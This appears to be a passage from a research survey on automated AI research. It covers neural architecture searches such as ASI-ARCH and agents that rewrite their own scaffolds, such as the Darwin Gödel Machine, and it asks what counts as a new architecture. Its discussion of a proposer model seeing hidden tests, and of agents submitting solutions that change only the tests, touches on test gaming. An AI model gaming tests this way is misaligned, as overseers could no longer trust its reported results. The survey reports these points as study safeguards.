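The finalists were also less efficient than DeltaNet, which trained at about 5,060 tokens per second. They trained 18% to 32% more slowly, needed 42% to 99% more memory, and processed prompts at little more than half of DeltaNet's speed. Every model trained on the same number of tokens, so the accuracy scores don't reflect these differences. In the same time, DeltaNet could have trained on 21% to 48% more text, which might have narrowed the accuracy gap. The search did little to discourage slow designs, because the monitor allowed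 anything above half of DeltaNet's speed and efficiency otherwise mattered only in the judge's assessment.

Some of the search's findings also improved models other than DeltaNet. The system summarized the patterns in its 105 designs as rules and applied them to three other families of linear-time models at 340 million parameters. Mamba2 gained 0.35 points and HGRN2 gained 0.14. GLA gained 2.05, but it had started more than two points behind the others and ended at about their level.

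### The "AlphaGo moment"

The paper first appeared in July 2025 under the title *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, which the current version replaces with a more modest one. Critics objected that small models and gains of about a point couldn't support the comparison with AlphaGo. AlphaGo had beaten one of the best players in the world under rules that everyone accepted. ASI-ARCH's designs beat other forms of linear attention on an average of tests that ranked two well-known human designs in the wrong order, and its models were far smaller than the ones people use.

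The first version also claimed to have found a scaling law for scientific discovery, because the number of winning designs grew almost in a straight line with the number of experiments. A search that never improved would produce the same line. If every design has a 6% chance of meeting a fixed standard, 1,773 designs will yield about 106 winners at a steady rate. The count does not show whether later winners are better than earlier ones. The current version keeps the graph but claims only that more compute reliably leads to more discoveries.

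*ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026), a paper by some of the same researchers about a more general system, reports the same architecture results as ASI-ARCH, with 1,773 rounds, 1,350 candidates, 105 winners and a gain of 0.97 points. These are almost certainly the same experiments, so they don't count as a second success. Two shorter reruns with a different language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, do provide some independent support for the search procedure. Each produced 120 small designs, and their scores improved in much the same way.

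### Settings, known components and new mechanisms

Each change that these systems keep involves a setting, a known component or a new mechanism. In the tic-tac-toe player, the size of the middle layer is a setting. A convolution would be a known component, because researchers have used convolutions for decades. A new mechanism would be an operation that nobody had used before.

Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, released in March 2026, mostly found better settings. An agent edits the file that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes and keeps the change if the model predicts unseen text better. In about two days, the agent tried some 700 changes and kept about 20, which together cut the time needed to train a model of GPT-2's quality from 2.02 hours to 1.80. The agent did the kind of work a careful engineer does. It tuned the optimizer's constants, the schedule for shrinking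 the weights and the random starting values. It also found that Karpathy had left a multiplier out of the attention layer, an omission that spread attention too thinly. The savings carried over to larger models.

The five-minute limit is better than ASI-ARCH's rule in that it accounts for speed. A model with a slow layer trains on less text in five minutes, so the layer has to help enough to make up for the difference. But the limit also favors changes that help early in training, and the agent would reject an idea that helps only after an hour.

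The best results against human designs come from arranging known components in new ways. In *Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures*, Pepe, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave 11 agents 24 hours to combine basic building blocks using a system called AIRA-Compose. The agents tested networks with millions of parameters, and the team enlarged the best designs to 350 million, 1 billion and 3 billion. This produced 14 architectures, some of them variants of the transformer and the rest hybrids that mix transformer parts with Mamba, an alternative that keeps a fixed-size memory. At 1 billion parameters, one transformer design was 2.4% more accurate than Meta's language model Llama 3.2, and one hybrid was 3.8% more accurate. Both families also outperformed designs from Composer, an earlier automated search.

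AIRA-Design, a harder task in the same paper, required 20 agents to write new attention mechanisms for long inputs instead of arranging existing parts. Their best designs came within 2.3% and 2.6% of the best human ones on two tests, matching documents and classifying text. The agents beat human designs when they rearranged known parts but did slightly worse when they had to write the mechanism. The tasks and baselines differ, so this is only a hint, but it fits the older searches, where staying close to a working design was much easier than inventing one. Agents in AIRA-Design also wrote training scripts for Karpathy's setup. A script by an agent using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reached 0.968 bits per byte, a measure of prediction error, which was lower than the best published result.

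AgentNAS, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 designed a network and then a set of possible variations on it, also used known parts. Its largest improvement came on the pictures projected onto a sphere, where the evolutionary search replaced blocks in the later part of the network and added a standard normalization layer and activation function near the beginning. The search could also multiply the learning rate by a factor from a quarter to four. Jeong and colleagues ran separate controls and attribute the gains mainly to the architecture rather than to such training settings.

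The language model's general knowledge of architectures seems to be enough for the system to do well, even when the model doesn't recognize the task and so can't simply recall the best published network for it. For seven of the 17 tasks, Jeong and colleagues hid the name and subject of the data, so the model could only inspect the examples. It worked out the subject once, for the chess data. The complete system had an average error of 13.1% on these seven tasks, compared with 15.0% for the best conventional search on each.

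ASI-ARCH is harder to classify. Researchers instructed it to make major changes, and its finalists have parts that DeltaNet lacks. FusionGatedFIRNet sends information along several paths at once, with short convolutions for nearby words and a delta-rule memory for distant ones. In the other finalists, the paths have weights that must add up to 1, so two equally useful paths get half each. FusionGatedFIRNet gives each path its own gate between 0 and 1, so two paths could both be open at 0.9. Each attention head can also control how long its memory lasts. Researchers already knew about gates, convolutions and fading memories, and most of the system's ideas came from its notes on human papers or from its own earlier experiments. The arrangement may be new, but it still uses DeltaNet's correction rule for the same purpose.

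The learning rules from *ASI-Evolve* may include the best candidates for new mechanisms. The system looked for alternatives to GRPO, which compares each answer with the average of its group. Compared with GRPO, the best ones raised scores by up to 12.5 points on problems from one mathematics competition and by up to 11.7 points on the 2024 AIME. The 2024 AIME has only 30 problems, so the second gain amounts to three or four of them. The paper presents these rules as mathematically new. *ASI-Evolve* also improved how training text is cleaned, which raised the average benchmark score by 3.96 points and the score on the knowledge test MMLU by more than 18 points.

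Yang's thesis *Continually Self-Improving AI* describes execution-grounded search, in which a language model proposes research ideas, a second program turns them into code and runs them on GPUs, and the model receives the results before proposing more. Within ten rounds, the search reached 69.4% accuracy on a mathematics task, compared with 48.0% for GRPO. It also cut the time needed to train a small language model to a set quality from 35.9 minutes to 19.7. Despite these large improvements, Yang says the search does not yet find fundamentally new methods.

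| System | Settings | Known components | New mechanisms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| autoresearch | Optimizer constants, weight shrinkage, starting values | A missing multiplier in attention | None |
| AIRA-Compose | – | Arrangements of transformer and Mamba parts | None reported |
| AgentNAS | Learning rate | Blocks, normalization layers, activation functions | None reported |
| AIRA-Design | Training scripts | – | Attention for long inputs, slightly below the best human designs |
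| ASI-ARCH | Minimum share for each path | Gates, convolutions, parallel paths | New routing between paths, around the old delta rule |
| ASI-Evolve (data and learning rules) | – | Cleaning of training text | Changes to GRPO that the paper presents as new |
| Execution-grounded search | Training recipes | Combinations of existing techniques | None that Yang considers fundamental |

### How soon the ideas run out

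A language model that writes code can in principle propose designs forever, but it may run out of useful ones much sooner. Jeong and colleagues attribute the plateau in AgentNAS to how language models propose designs. Each proposal is nearly a fresh guess from what the model already knows, and the model doesn't systematically test how one choice affects another. A conventional search does test these effects, so it could still find gains.

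In the ASI-ARCH paper, Xu and colleagues report no sign of saturation because the number of designs above a fixed threshold kept growing. But that number can grow while the best score stalls. In one of the reruns, the best score reached 2.35 out of 3 within the first 20 designs, stayed there until at least the hundredth, and rose to 2.52 by the last. In the main run, about 78% of the winning designs found after the first 900 experiments had a parent from those 900. Xu and colleagues see this as good use of strong early work, but it may also mean that the later experiments produced few designs worth building on.

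In another run, the team had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 search the literature and write new notes to replace the ones people had prepared. This automated the reading, though the model still relied on papers written by people. The best score reached 2.55 within 80 designs, slightly higher than in the rerun with the human notes, but each version was run only once, so the difference could be due to chance.

Execution-grounded search also tended to stall early. Its developers tried to fix this by using reinforcement learning to train the model that proposes the ideas, with the measured results as the reward. Storing notes and past results, as these systems do, leaves the language model's weights unchanged, whereas this training could have made the model itself a better researcher. The average proposal improved, but the best ones did not, because the model learned to repeat a few simple ideas that reliably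 worked.

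## Agents that rewrite their own code around a fixed model

A coding agent can also edit its own code. The program that added a layer to the tic-tac-toe network did not do this, and neither did the systems that wrote new attention layers. A coding agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, which is a folder of text files that the agent can edit with the same tools it uses on any other software. The edited version can then make the next edit. The model's weights stay the same, because training a new model would cost far more than changing a file.

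Two earlier systems each contained part of this idea. In Automated Design of Agentic Systems (ADAS), by Shengran Hu and colleagues, a "meta-agent" writes new agents as code, tests them and stores the results, but the meta-agent itself stays the same. STOP, the Self-Taught Optimizer by Eric Zelikman and colleagues, starts with a simple program that prompts a language model to improve a piece of code. STOP runs this program on the program's own source code and selects new versions by how well they improve other programs.

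### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents a coding agent that solves programming tasks and also edits its own code. The theoretical Gödel machine needs a proof before it accepts a change, but this system relies on tests and keeps an archive of variants, as in Darwinian evolution. The first agent had only two tools, one to run shell commands and one to display or overwrite entire files.

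Each round starts with the choice of a parent from the archive. An agent's chance of selection is proportional to

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) · 1 / (1 + n)

where α is the share of tasks it solved and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. The first factor favors high scores and the second favors agents with few children. Here is an example with three agents.

| Agent | Tasks solved | Working children | Weight | Chance of selection |
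| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 50% | 4 | 0.50 × 1/5 = 0.10 | 24% |
| B | 40% | 0 | 0.27 × 1 = 0.27 | 65% |
| C | 20% | 0 | 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 | 11% |

Next, OpenAI's o1 model reads the parent's code and the log of a task the parent failed, then proposes one general improvement. The parent, running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, implements the proposal in its own code, which produces a child. The program tests the child on ten tasks. If the child can still edit code, it is tested on 50 more, and the strongest agents in the SWE-bench runs go on to 200.

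The archive keeps every child that runs and can edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. This was useful because two ancestors of the best agent on SWE-bench scored lower than their own parents.

One weakness of the setup is that o1 also receives the hidden tests for the failed task, so its proposals could reveal answers. Zhang, Hu and colleagues inspected the logs and edits and found no sign of this. The best agent from the SWE-bench run also solved 28.9% of the tasks on the other benchmark, Polyglot, where memorized SWE-bench answers would not have helped. The first agent solved 14.2%.

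### What the edits achieved

SWE-bench Verified consists of real problems from Python projects, although some of its tests later proved faulty. Polyglot has programming exercises in six languages. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On the full set of Polyglot exercises, the success rate rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. OpenHands, the best open-source agent whose results the SWE-bench team had checked, solved 51.0% of the same SWE-bench tasks with the same model. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

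Most of the edits improved how the agent handled files and failed attempts. New versions could view a range of lines instead of a whole file, and replace a phrase without rewriting the surrounding text. They summarized the conversation when it grew too long for the model. They also checked whether a solution was empty or changed only the tests, and tried again if so. The best agent produced several solutions and had a language model choose between them. Small details of the code mattered a great deal. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) points to two agents that both received finer editing tools, yet one solved 23.3% of its tasks and the other solved 40.5%.

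Zhang, Hu and colleagues removed parts of the system to find out which ones mattered. The Polyglot scores in the table come from a subset of 50 exercises.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First agent, before any edits | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The first agent makes all the edits | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
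| No archive, so the newest agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

When the first agent made all the edits, as the fixed meta-agent does in ADAS, the system still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 when improved agents made the edits. So most of the improvement came from trying many scaffolds, and roughly a third came from using improved agents as editors. That third is uncertain because the full system cost more than twice as much as the version with a fixed editor, although both ran for the same number of rounds. With an equal budget, the fixed-editor version might have narrowed the gap.

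There is more direct evidence that the agents became better editors. In the full system, 51% of the child agents could still edit code, compared with 33% when the first agent did all the editing, so the improved agents apparently broke their own code less often. The Polyglot result is also fairly repeatable, averaging 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points over three runs.

### Scoring a whole line of descent

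A high score doesn't guarantee good descendants. An edit might help an agent with today's tasks but leave its code so tangled that later edits break it. Another agent might score poorly but have a clean design that is easy to extend. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) describes a system that picks the agent with the best combination of test score, cost and speed as the next editor, with half the weight on the score. It doesn't consider how good that agent's descendants are likely to be.

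Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, proposed judging an agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. What they would like to know is how good the best agent in the clade will be when the search ends. Since nobody can know this in advance, the program estimates it from the share of tests that the agent and its existing descendants have passed:

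tests passed in the clade / (tests passed + tests failed in the clade)

In the following made-up family tree, A and B are both children of the first agent, and each agent has taken ten tests.

| Agent | Parent | Its own tests passed | Tests passed in its clade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | First agent | 7 of 10 (70%) | 12 of 30 (40%) |
| A1 | A | 3 of 10 (30%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| A2 | A | 2 of 10 (20%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
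| B | First agent | 4 of 10 (40%) | 16 of 30 (53%) |
| B1 | B | 6 of 10 (60%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| B2 | B1 | 6 of 10 (60%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |

A search guided by individual scores would edit A again, although both of A's children turned out much worse. Clade scores are higher for B's family, and within it they are highest for B1 and B2. The program draws a random value for each agent from a range around its estimate and edits the agent with the highest draw, so it doesn't always choose the agent with the highest estimate. The range is wide when an agent has had few tests, so one with little evidence against it can still be chosen.

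An agent's descendants can have a low average even if one of them is excellent. The program reduces this problem by giving more tests to agents that are doing well, so their results count for more. It also tests agents on one task at a time, so it can stop testing an agent that keeps failing and save computation.

Wang and colleagues tested how well such measures track an agent's long-term value. Across two benchmarks, the correlations were between 0.27 and 0.44 for the two earlier systems' measures, and 0.63 and 0.78 for the clade measure. The final agents differed less. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the clade-guided search reached 56.7% and the better of the two earlier methods 53.3%, a difference of two tasks, though the clade-guided search used less than half as much processor time. According to The Decoder's *A self-rewriting AI from KAUST revives Jürgen Schmidhuber’s vision*, its best agent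 solved 61.4% of all 500 tasks with OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, more than the leading human-designed agent did with the same model.

The later *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) changes the evidence an agent sees before it edits its code. The agent compares its failures on several tasks, or compares its attempt at a task with that of an agent from another lineage. A mistake that appears in two logs is more likely to come from the scaffold than from one odd task. With a small Qwen model and 24 edits, this system raised the success rate on 60 Polyglot exercises from 50.8% to 93.2%, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 77.9%. On SWE-bench, its lead was only three tasks out of 60. The team could run only a few repeats, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

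### Agents that edit how they improve

The Darwin Gödel Machine uses a human-written procedure to turn a failed task into a proposed edit, and its agents can't change that procedure. The system can still get better at improving itself because editing an agent is a programming task. This wouldn't work for an agent that writes poetry, since writing better poems doesn't help it edit its own code.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, put the part that solves tasks and the part that makes improvements into a single program, and let the agent edit all of it. They tested the system on programming, paper review and robot training. In paper review, the agent predicts whether a conference accepted a paper. In robot training, it writes a reward function, which a separate program uses to train a simulated four-legged robot. The agents practiced on making the robot walk forward, and the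 final test was to make it raise its body as high as possible. The scores below are medians of five runs on new tasks.

| Version | Paper review | Robot training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed improvement procedure | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted to each task by people | 0.590 | 0.348 |
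| Existing human-designed solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The original Darwin Gödel Machine scored 0.0 on both tasks, so people had to adapt it, while hyperagents did not need this work. Hyperagents also scored higher than the adapted version, but the differences were not statistically significant. On Polyglot, hyperagents' score rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to the Darwin Gödel Machine's.

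The agents' changes to themselves included adding a lasting memory and a record of which versions had performed well. To test whether such changes help with unfamiliar work, the team took the part of each evolved agent that makes improvements and moved it to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. Each part had 50 attempts to produce a better grader and could not change itself. The median gain was zero for the first agent's part and for parts from the adapted Darwin Gödel Machine, while parts from hyperagents produced large gains.

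This is good evidence that the agents learned something general about making improvements, but what they learned may be simple. The first agent scored 0.0 in paper review and mathematics grading because it didn't give its answers in the required format. An improving part that has learned to check the format can produce a large gain at once, even if it has learned nothing else.

Most edits still fail. *Predict Before You Modify* (2026) reports that a median of only 5% of the programming agents produced by hyperagents, or two of the 40 in a run, qualified for a full test by solving at least four of ten preliminary tasks. A version of hyperagents that predicts the effects of edits before making them raised the share to 45%.

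Other agents change their code while it is running. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Gödel Agent, which replaces parts of its own program in memory, and Live-SWE-Agent, which adds to its tools as it works on a software problem. These changes can help with the current task, whereas changes in the archive systems can help only after a round of testing.

People still decide a great deal in all these systems. In the main hyperagents experiments, the researchers fixed the language models, the tasks, the testing method and the rule for choosing parents. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say they haven't shown self-improvement that speeds itself up.

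### Does a better scaffold help a different model?

If an evolved scaffold works only with the model it evolved around, every new model will need another search. The table shows the results when researchers kept the scaffold and changed the model.

| System | Benchmark | Model during the search | New model | First scaffold | Evolved scaffold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
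| Darwin Gödel Machine | SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Polyglot | o3-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | SWE-bench | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.0% | 70.0% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | SWE-bench | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.0% | 75.0% |

The scaffold helped every new model, but by very different amounts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained 40.5 points on SWE-bench and only 1.2 on Polyglot. The Polyglot edits had roughly doubled the score of o3-mini, the model that solved the exercises during the search. Those edits probably made up for weaknesses in o3-mini that Claude 3.7 Sonnet didn't have.

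Part of the large gains came from fixing a simple first scaffold that evidently limited the stronger models. With that scaffold, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did much worse than the small Qwen model, which scored 68.3%. A competent human engineer might have fixed the scaffold too.

Evolved scaffolds carry over less reliably to harder tasks. When Liu, Liu and colleagues moved scaffolds from Polyglot to part of SWE-bench Pro, which involves larger software projects, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's scaffold lowered the score from 16.7% to 13.3%, while their own system's scaffold raised it to 26.7%.

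### Can a scaffold give a model a new ability?

A good scaffold can sometimes make up for a smaller model. With the scaffold from the Mendel Gödel Machine, the small Qwen model scored higher on Polyglot than OpenAI's GPT-5. Liu, Liu and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-5 has about 117 times as many parameters. The comparison is slightly uneven because they took GPT-5's score from a public leaderboard and didn't test GPT-5 with the evolved scaffold.

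This counts as a new ability if one measures the complete system, which can solve exercises that it couldn't solve before, but not if one measures the Qwen model alone, because its weights encode the same knowledge under either scaffold.

If a model never solves a problem, more attempts won't help. But a scaffold can break the problem into steps the model can do, or give the model a tool for the part it can't do. For example, a model that makes mistakes when multiplying long numbers can get the right answer by running a calculator program. The calculator does the multiplication, and the model only has to call it when it's needed.

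An agent that writes its own scaffold is also limited by its model's ability to think of useful changes and program them correctly. The model also has to work out from the logs why an attempt failed, so Liu, Liu and colleagues warn that a model that programs well but reasons less well in general may improve itself less. The models that most need a better scaffold may therefore be the least able to write one. A stronger model could write it for them, and the DeepSeek results show that a scaffold can also be transferred from a weaker model to a stronger one.

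### Is the new agent a successor?

Li and colleagues think the Darwin Gödel Machine meets all four of their conditions for recursive self-design. The system is open to inspection and change, an AI proposes the changes, tests determine which ones survive, and the survivors can start further rounds. In their account, people supply the first agent, the tests and the rules of the search, and the AI then produces the later versions. The new agent is also a successor in the ordinary sense, because it runs different code, does the old agent's job better, and can take over writing the next version.

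The main argument against calling a rewritten agent a successor is that its most capable part, the language model, never changes. An agent with a new editing tool still relies on the same model to understand the problem and write the solution. Human engineers make the same kinds of edits. The Darwin Gödel Machine began with a deliberately simple scaffold and ended one point below OpenHands on SWE-bench, so most of its progress was catching up with existing designs.

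Matching human-built agents is still difficult for an agent that has to do it in one project. *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (2026) describes a test in which coding agents had to build other agents for mathematics, science and programming tasks. Few of the resulting agents matched the human-built ones, and none fully surpassed them on the science questions or SWE-bench. The archive systems may do better because they can try dozens of versions and build on whichever ones work.

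A second objection is to the word "recursive". Luo and colleagues set two conditions for it. What a system keeps from earlier improvements must make its next revision better, and the improved reviser must help produce its own next improvement. The larger share of working child agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine suggests that it meets the first condition. The second is harder to establish, because a later agent may produce better children simply by starting from better code. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) found 26 studies that claimed a better improvement procedure, but only four compared an earlier and a later procedure from the same starting point with the same budget.

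It seems fair to call these agents AI-built successors at the level of the scaffold, though the AI has not built a new model. The same method could in principle be used to change the model too. Zhang, Hu and colleagues envisage agents that rewrite their own training scripts and train a new language model, but they left this out of their experiments because of the computation and complexity involved.

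## What would count as a genuinely new architecture

An AI agent could train its own replacement using an architecture that people designed years ago. Whether AI systems can also invent architectures depends on what counts as a new one. Requiring a new architecture to contain something nobody has used before would be too strict, because it would exclude even the transformer, the 2017 design behind modern language models.

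### Six tests and what they miss

Whether a design lies outside the search space that people defined is a poor test of whether it is new. If the tic-tac-toe script can try layers of up to 100 units, a layer of 101 would pass the test, but it is hardly an invention. No design from a language model that can write any Python program would pass, however original, because the model's search space already includes every such program.

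Another test is whether the design contains a mechanism that is missing from the literature the system had access to. A nonsensical mechanism can easily pass this test. For example, probably nobody has published a layer that multiplies its input by the day of the month. The test is also hard to apply to a language model, because its training text includes far more papers than people give it directly.

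A stricter standard is that the design must change how information flows, not just sizes or settings. Adding a second layer to the tic-tac-toe network increases its capacity, but information still passes through every layer in order. A direct link from the inputs to the outputs would change the flow. However, such a change may be useless, and some valuable discoveries, such as a better way to divide compute between model size and the amount of training text, don't change the flow.

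Other tests are based on results. If a design's advantage persists or grows as models get larger, it isn't just a trick for small networks, but the experiments take a lot of compute, and a well-chosen setting can pass too. If the design succeeds on tasks that weren't used to select it, the search didn't overfit to the selection tasks. A well-chosen setting can also pass this test, and a real invention may fail it because it suits only one kind of data.

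Adoption by other researchers is the hardest test to pass by luck, but it takes years and depends on chips, software and fashion as well as merit. Citations are a poor substitute. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) points out that researchers often cite a method or a piece of software only because they used it, regardless of how large an intellectual advance it was.

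The search space, literature and information flow tests measure novelty, and the scale, transfer and adoption tests measure value. A design needs some of both to count as an important new architecture.

### The transformer had old parts

Before 2017, the leading language systems were recurrent networks, which carry a summary of the text forward from word to word. One type, the LSTM, dates from 1997. Attention first appeared in a 2014 paper on translation, whose system, RNNSearch, added it to a recurrent network so that each word of the translation could draw directly on any word of the original. Besides attention, the transformer has residual connections, which image networks already used. According to *Machine Learning* (2025), these keep the training signal from fading, as gates do in a recurrent network. The transformer's feed-forward layers were older still. Multi-head attention, which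 runs several attention operations side by side, was new, but it was a modest addition to a known mechanism.

The bigger change was removing the recurrence. In a recurrent network, information from the first word of a sentence goes through 99 updates to reach the hundredth, and each update can lose some of it. In a transformer, one attention step connects any two words. The network can also process all the words at once during training, because it doesn't have to finish one word before starting the next. RNNSearch had attention but still had to read and write in order. *From Vanishing Gradients to Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that the first transformer trained for 3.5 days on eight GPUs and had BLEU scores of 28.4 on English–German translation and 41.8 on English–French. BLEU measures overlap with human translations.

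The transformer is the best answer to the objection that recombination is never invention. Its parts were mostly old, but no earlier combination of them both connected all words directly and allowed training in parallel. A fair test of a recombination is therefore whether it can do something that its parts and their earlier combinations could not.

The transformer also lay outside the search spaces of its time. For language, Zoph and Le's controller designed only recurrent cells, so no amount of searching could have removed the recurrence. Human researchers were searching in the same area. *Massive Exploration of Neural Machine Translation Architectures*, also from 2017, systematically compared settings for the recurrent translation models that the transformer soon replaced.

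The transformer also did well on the tests of value. Its developers built it for translation, and *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) lists later uses in image recognition, in models that combine pictures and text, and in the protein-folding system AlphaFold. Nobody could have known all of these uses in 2017, so a verdict on a recent AI-made design has to be provisional.

### A constant saving and a better exponent

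A model's prediction error, or loss, falls as developers spend more compute on training. Part of it never disappears, because nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty. The rest, the reducible loss, roughly follows a power law:

reducible loss = A · C^(−α)

C is the compute, and α determines how quickly the loss falls. Some improvements lower A and leave α unchanged, which saves the same fraction of compute at every size. Others raise α, so the saving grows with the amount of compute.

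Suppose an older design has an exponent of 0.050, a newer one has 0.055, and both have the same reducible loss at 10¹⁸ operations. Increasing compute by a factor of 10⁸, to 10²⁶ operations, multiplies the newer design's reducible loss by 10^(−0.44), or 0.363, and the older design's by 10^(−0.40), or 0.398. To reach 0.363, the older design needs an increase of 10^(0.44/0.050), or 10^8.8, which is 6.3 times as much compute as the newer one uses. The table compares this with a constant 1.2-fold saving in compute.

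| Compute used by the newer design | Compute the older design needs, if the newer one has the better exponent | Compute the older design needs, if the newer one has a constant saving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10¹⁶ | 0.6 times as much | 1.2 times as much |
| 10¹⁸ | the same | 1.2 times as much |
| 10²⁰ | 1.6 times as much | 1.2 times as much |
| 10²² | 2.5 times as much | 1.2 times as much |
| 10²⁶ | 6.3 times as much | 1.2 times as much |

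ASI-ARCH ranked its designs in small experiments that took roughly 10¹⁷ operations each. At that size, shown in the first row, the older design in this example needs only about 80% as much compute as the newer one. An automated search that ranked designs at this size would keep designs that save a constant fraction of compute and discard the newer design, even though it needs less compute at larger sizes.

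### How much past progress depended on scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured scaling exponents for real architectures. They trained LSTMs and transformers of up to 29 million parameters on web text, tuned the learning rate separately for each family, and fitted a power law to the best loss at each level of compute.

| Architecture | Exponent α |
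| --- | --- |
| LSTM | 0.067 |
| Transformer with early-style parts | 0.089 |
| Transformer with modern parts | 0.093 |

The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. With these exponents, every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies its advantage over the LSTM by about 2.4.

The two transformers differ in their activation functions, normalization, position encodings and learning-rate schedules. The newer versions of these gave roughly constant savings, most of them less than twofold. Gundlach and colleagues treat the difference between 0.089 and 0.093 as negligible, but if it is real, it would grow to a factor of about 2.3 over eight powers of ten.

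An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to the compute typical of notable 2023 models and could account for a factor of about 3,360. The move from LSTMs to transformers contributed a factor of 352, dividing compute better between model size and training text contributed 3.7, and everything else contributed 2.6. On a logarithmic scale, where factors add instead of multiplying, the change of architecture accounts for 72% of the total. For a small developer using 10¹⁶ operations, the same advances may have improved efficiency only 20-fold.

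The total is very uncertain, because 2023's models used more than ten thousand times as much compute as the experiments. Changing the gap between the exponents by 25% could put the total as low as 485 or as high as 35,860. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap. Some earlier studies found that architecture hardly changes the exponent, although one on speech also found steeper improvement for transformers. The experiments are good evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with compute, but weaker evidence of how large it has become.

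The result of a scale test also depends on which architecture researchers use as the baseline. A mixture-of-experts transformer uses only part of its network for each token, so it needs about half as much compute as an ordinary transformer. As training budgets rise, that advantage stays about the same, but its advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year. An AI-made design could therefore seem to improve with scale only because the researchers compared it with an old architecture.

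Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress comes in rare jumps between architectures, separated by long periods of small refinements, and that future progress may depend on another jump. It therefore matters whether AI systems can produce such a jump or only small refinements.

### Testing the designs that AI systems have made

ASI-ARCH is the best-documented case. The table compares its five finalists with the transformer.

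| Test | Transformer | ASI-ARCH's finalists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outside the search space | Yes, judged by the automated searches of its time | Unclear, since the models could write any code within one layer |
| Mechanism absent from the literature | Mostly no | Mostly no |
| Different flow of information | Yes, a direct link between any two words | Partly, with new routes around an existing kind of memory |
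| Advantage persists or grows with scale | Grows, compared with LSTMs | Still present at 1.3 billion parameters, but no measured exponent |
| Works on tasks that did not select it | Yes, including images and proteins | Small average gain on new text benchmarks |
| Adoption | Very wide | Not shown |

Xu and colleagues tried to measure originality directly by having a language model label the origin of each component in the 1,773 designs. It attributed 51.7% to the notes on human papers, 38.2% to the system's own earlier experiments and 10.1% to original ideas. In the best 105 designs, 6.6% of components were labeled original. Those designs mostly used gates and convolutions, and rarely used exotic mechanisms, such as ones inspired by physics. Xu and colleagues think a system should work this way in such a specialized field.

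The labels are weak evidence of whether an idea is new. An idea was labeled "original" if it didn't seem to come from the notes or earlier experiments, but it could have come from one of the many other papers that the models writing the designs had learned about in training. An idea that came from analyzing an experiment might also be new to the world and still be labeled "experience". And 6.6% would be only around 20 components among the winners, based on a separate count of about three named components per design, so another classifier could change the result.

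Language models are unreliable judges of novelty. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026), a model called Astra graded the novelty of research questions after receiving a list of papers. Questions that researchers had already answered got an average grade of 1.10 when the list included the answering paper and 3.42 when it didn't. Open questions got 3.27 with a list of papers on the same topic, so Astra rated answered questions as slightly more novel than open ones when the answering paper was missing. Models also make the opposite mistake. When the test combined real terms into open questions, the share of answers that implied earlier work rose from 1% for nonsense to 19% for plausible gaps in the literature. Models may therefore mistake a good new idea for existing work because it is plausible.

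The results of earlier automated searches also passed some tests and failed others. The Evolved Transformer's advantage was largest in small models, which counts against it on the scale test. Primer's squared ReLU activation, the Lion optimizer and DiscoRL's learning rule did better on adoption or transfer, but none is a whole architecture.

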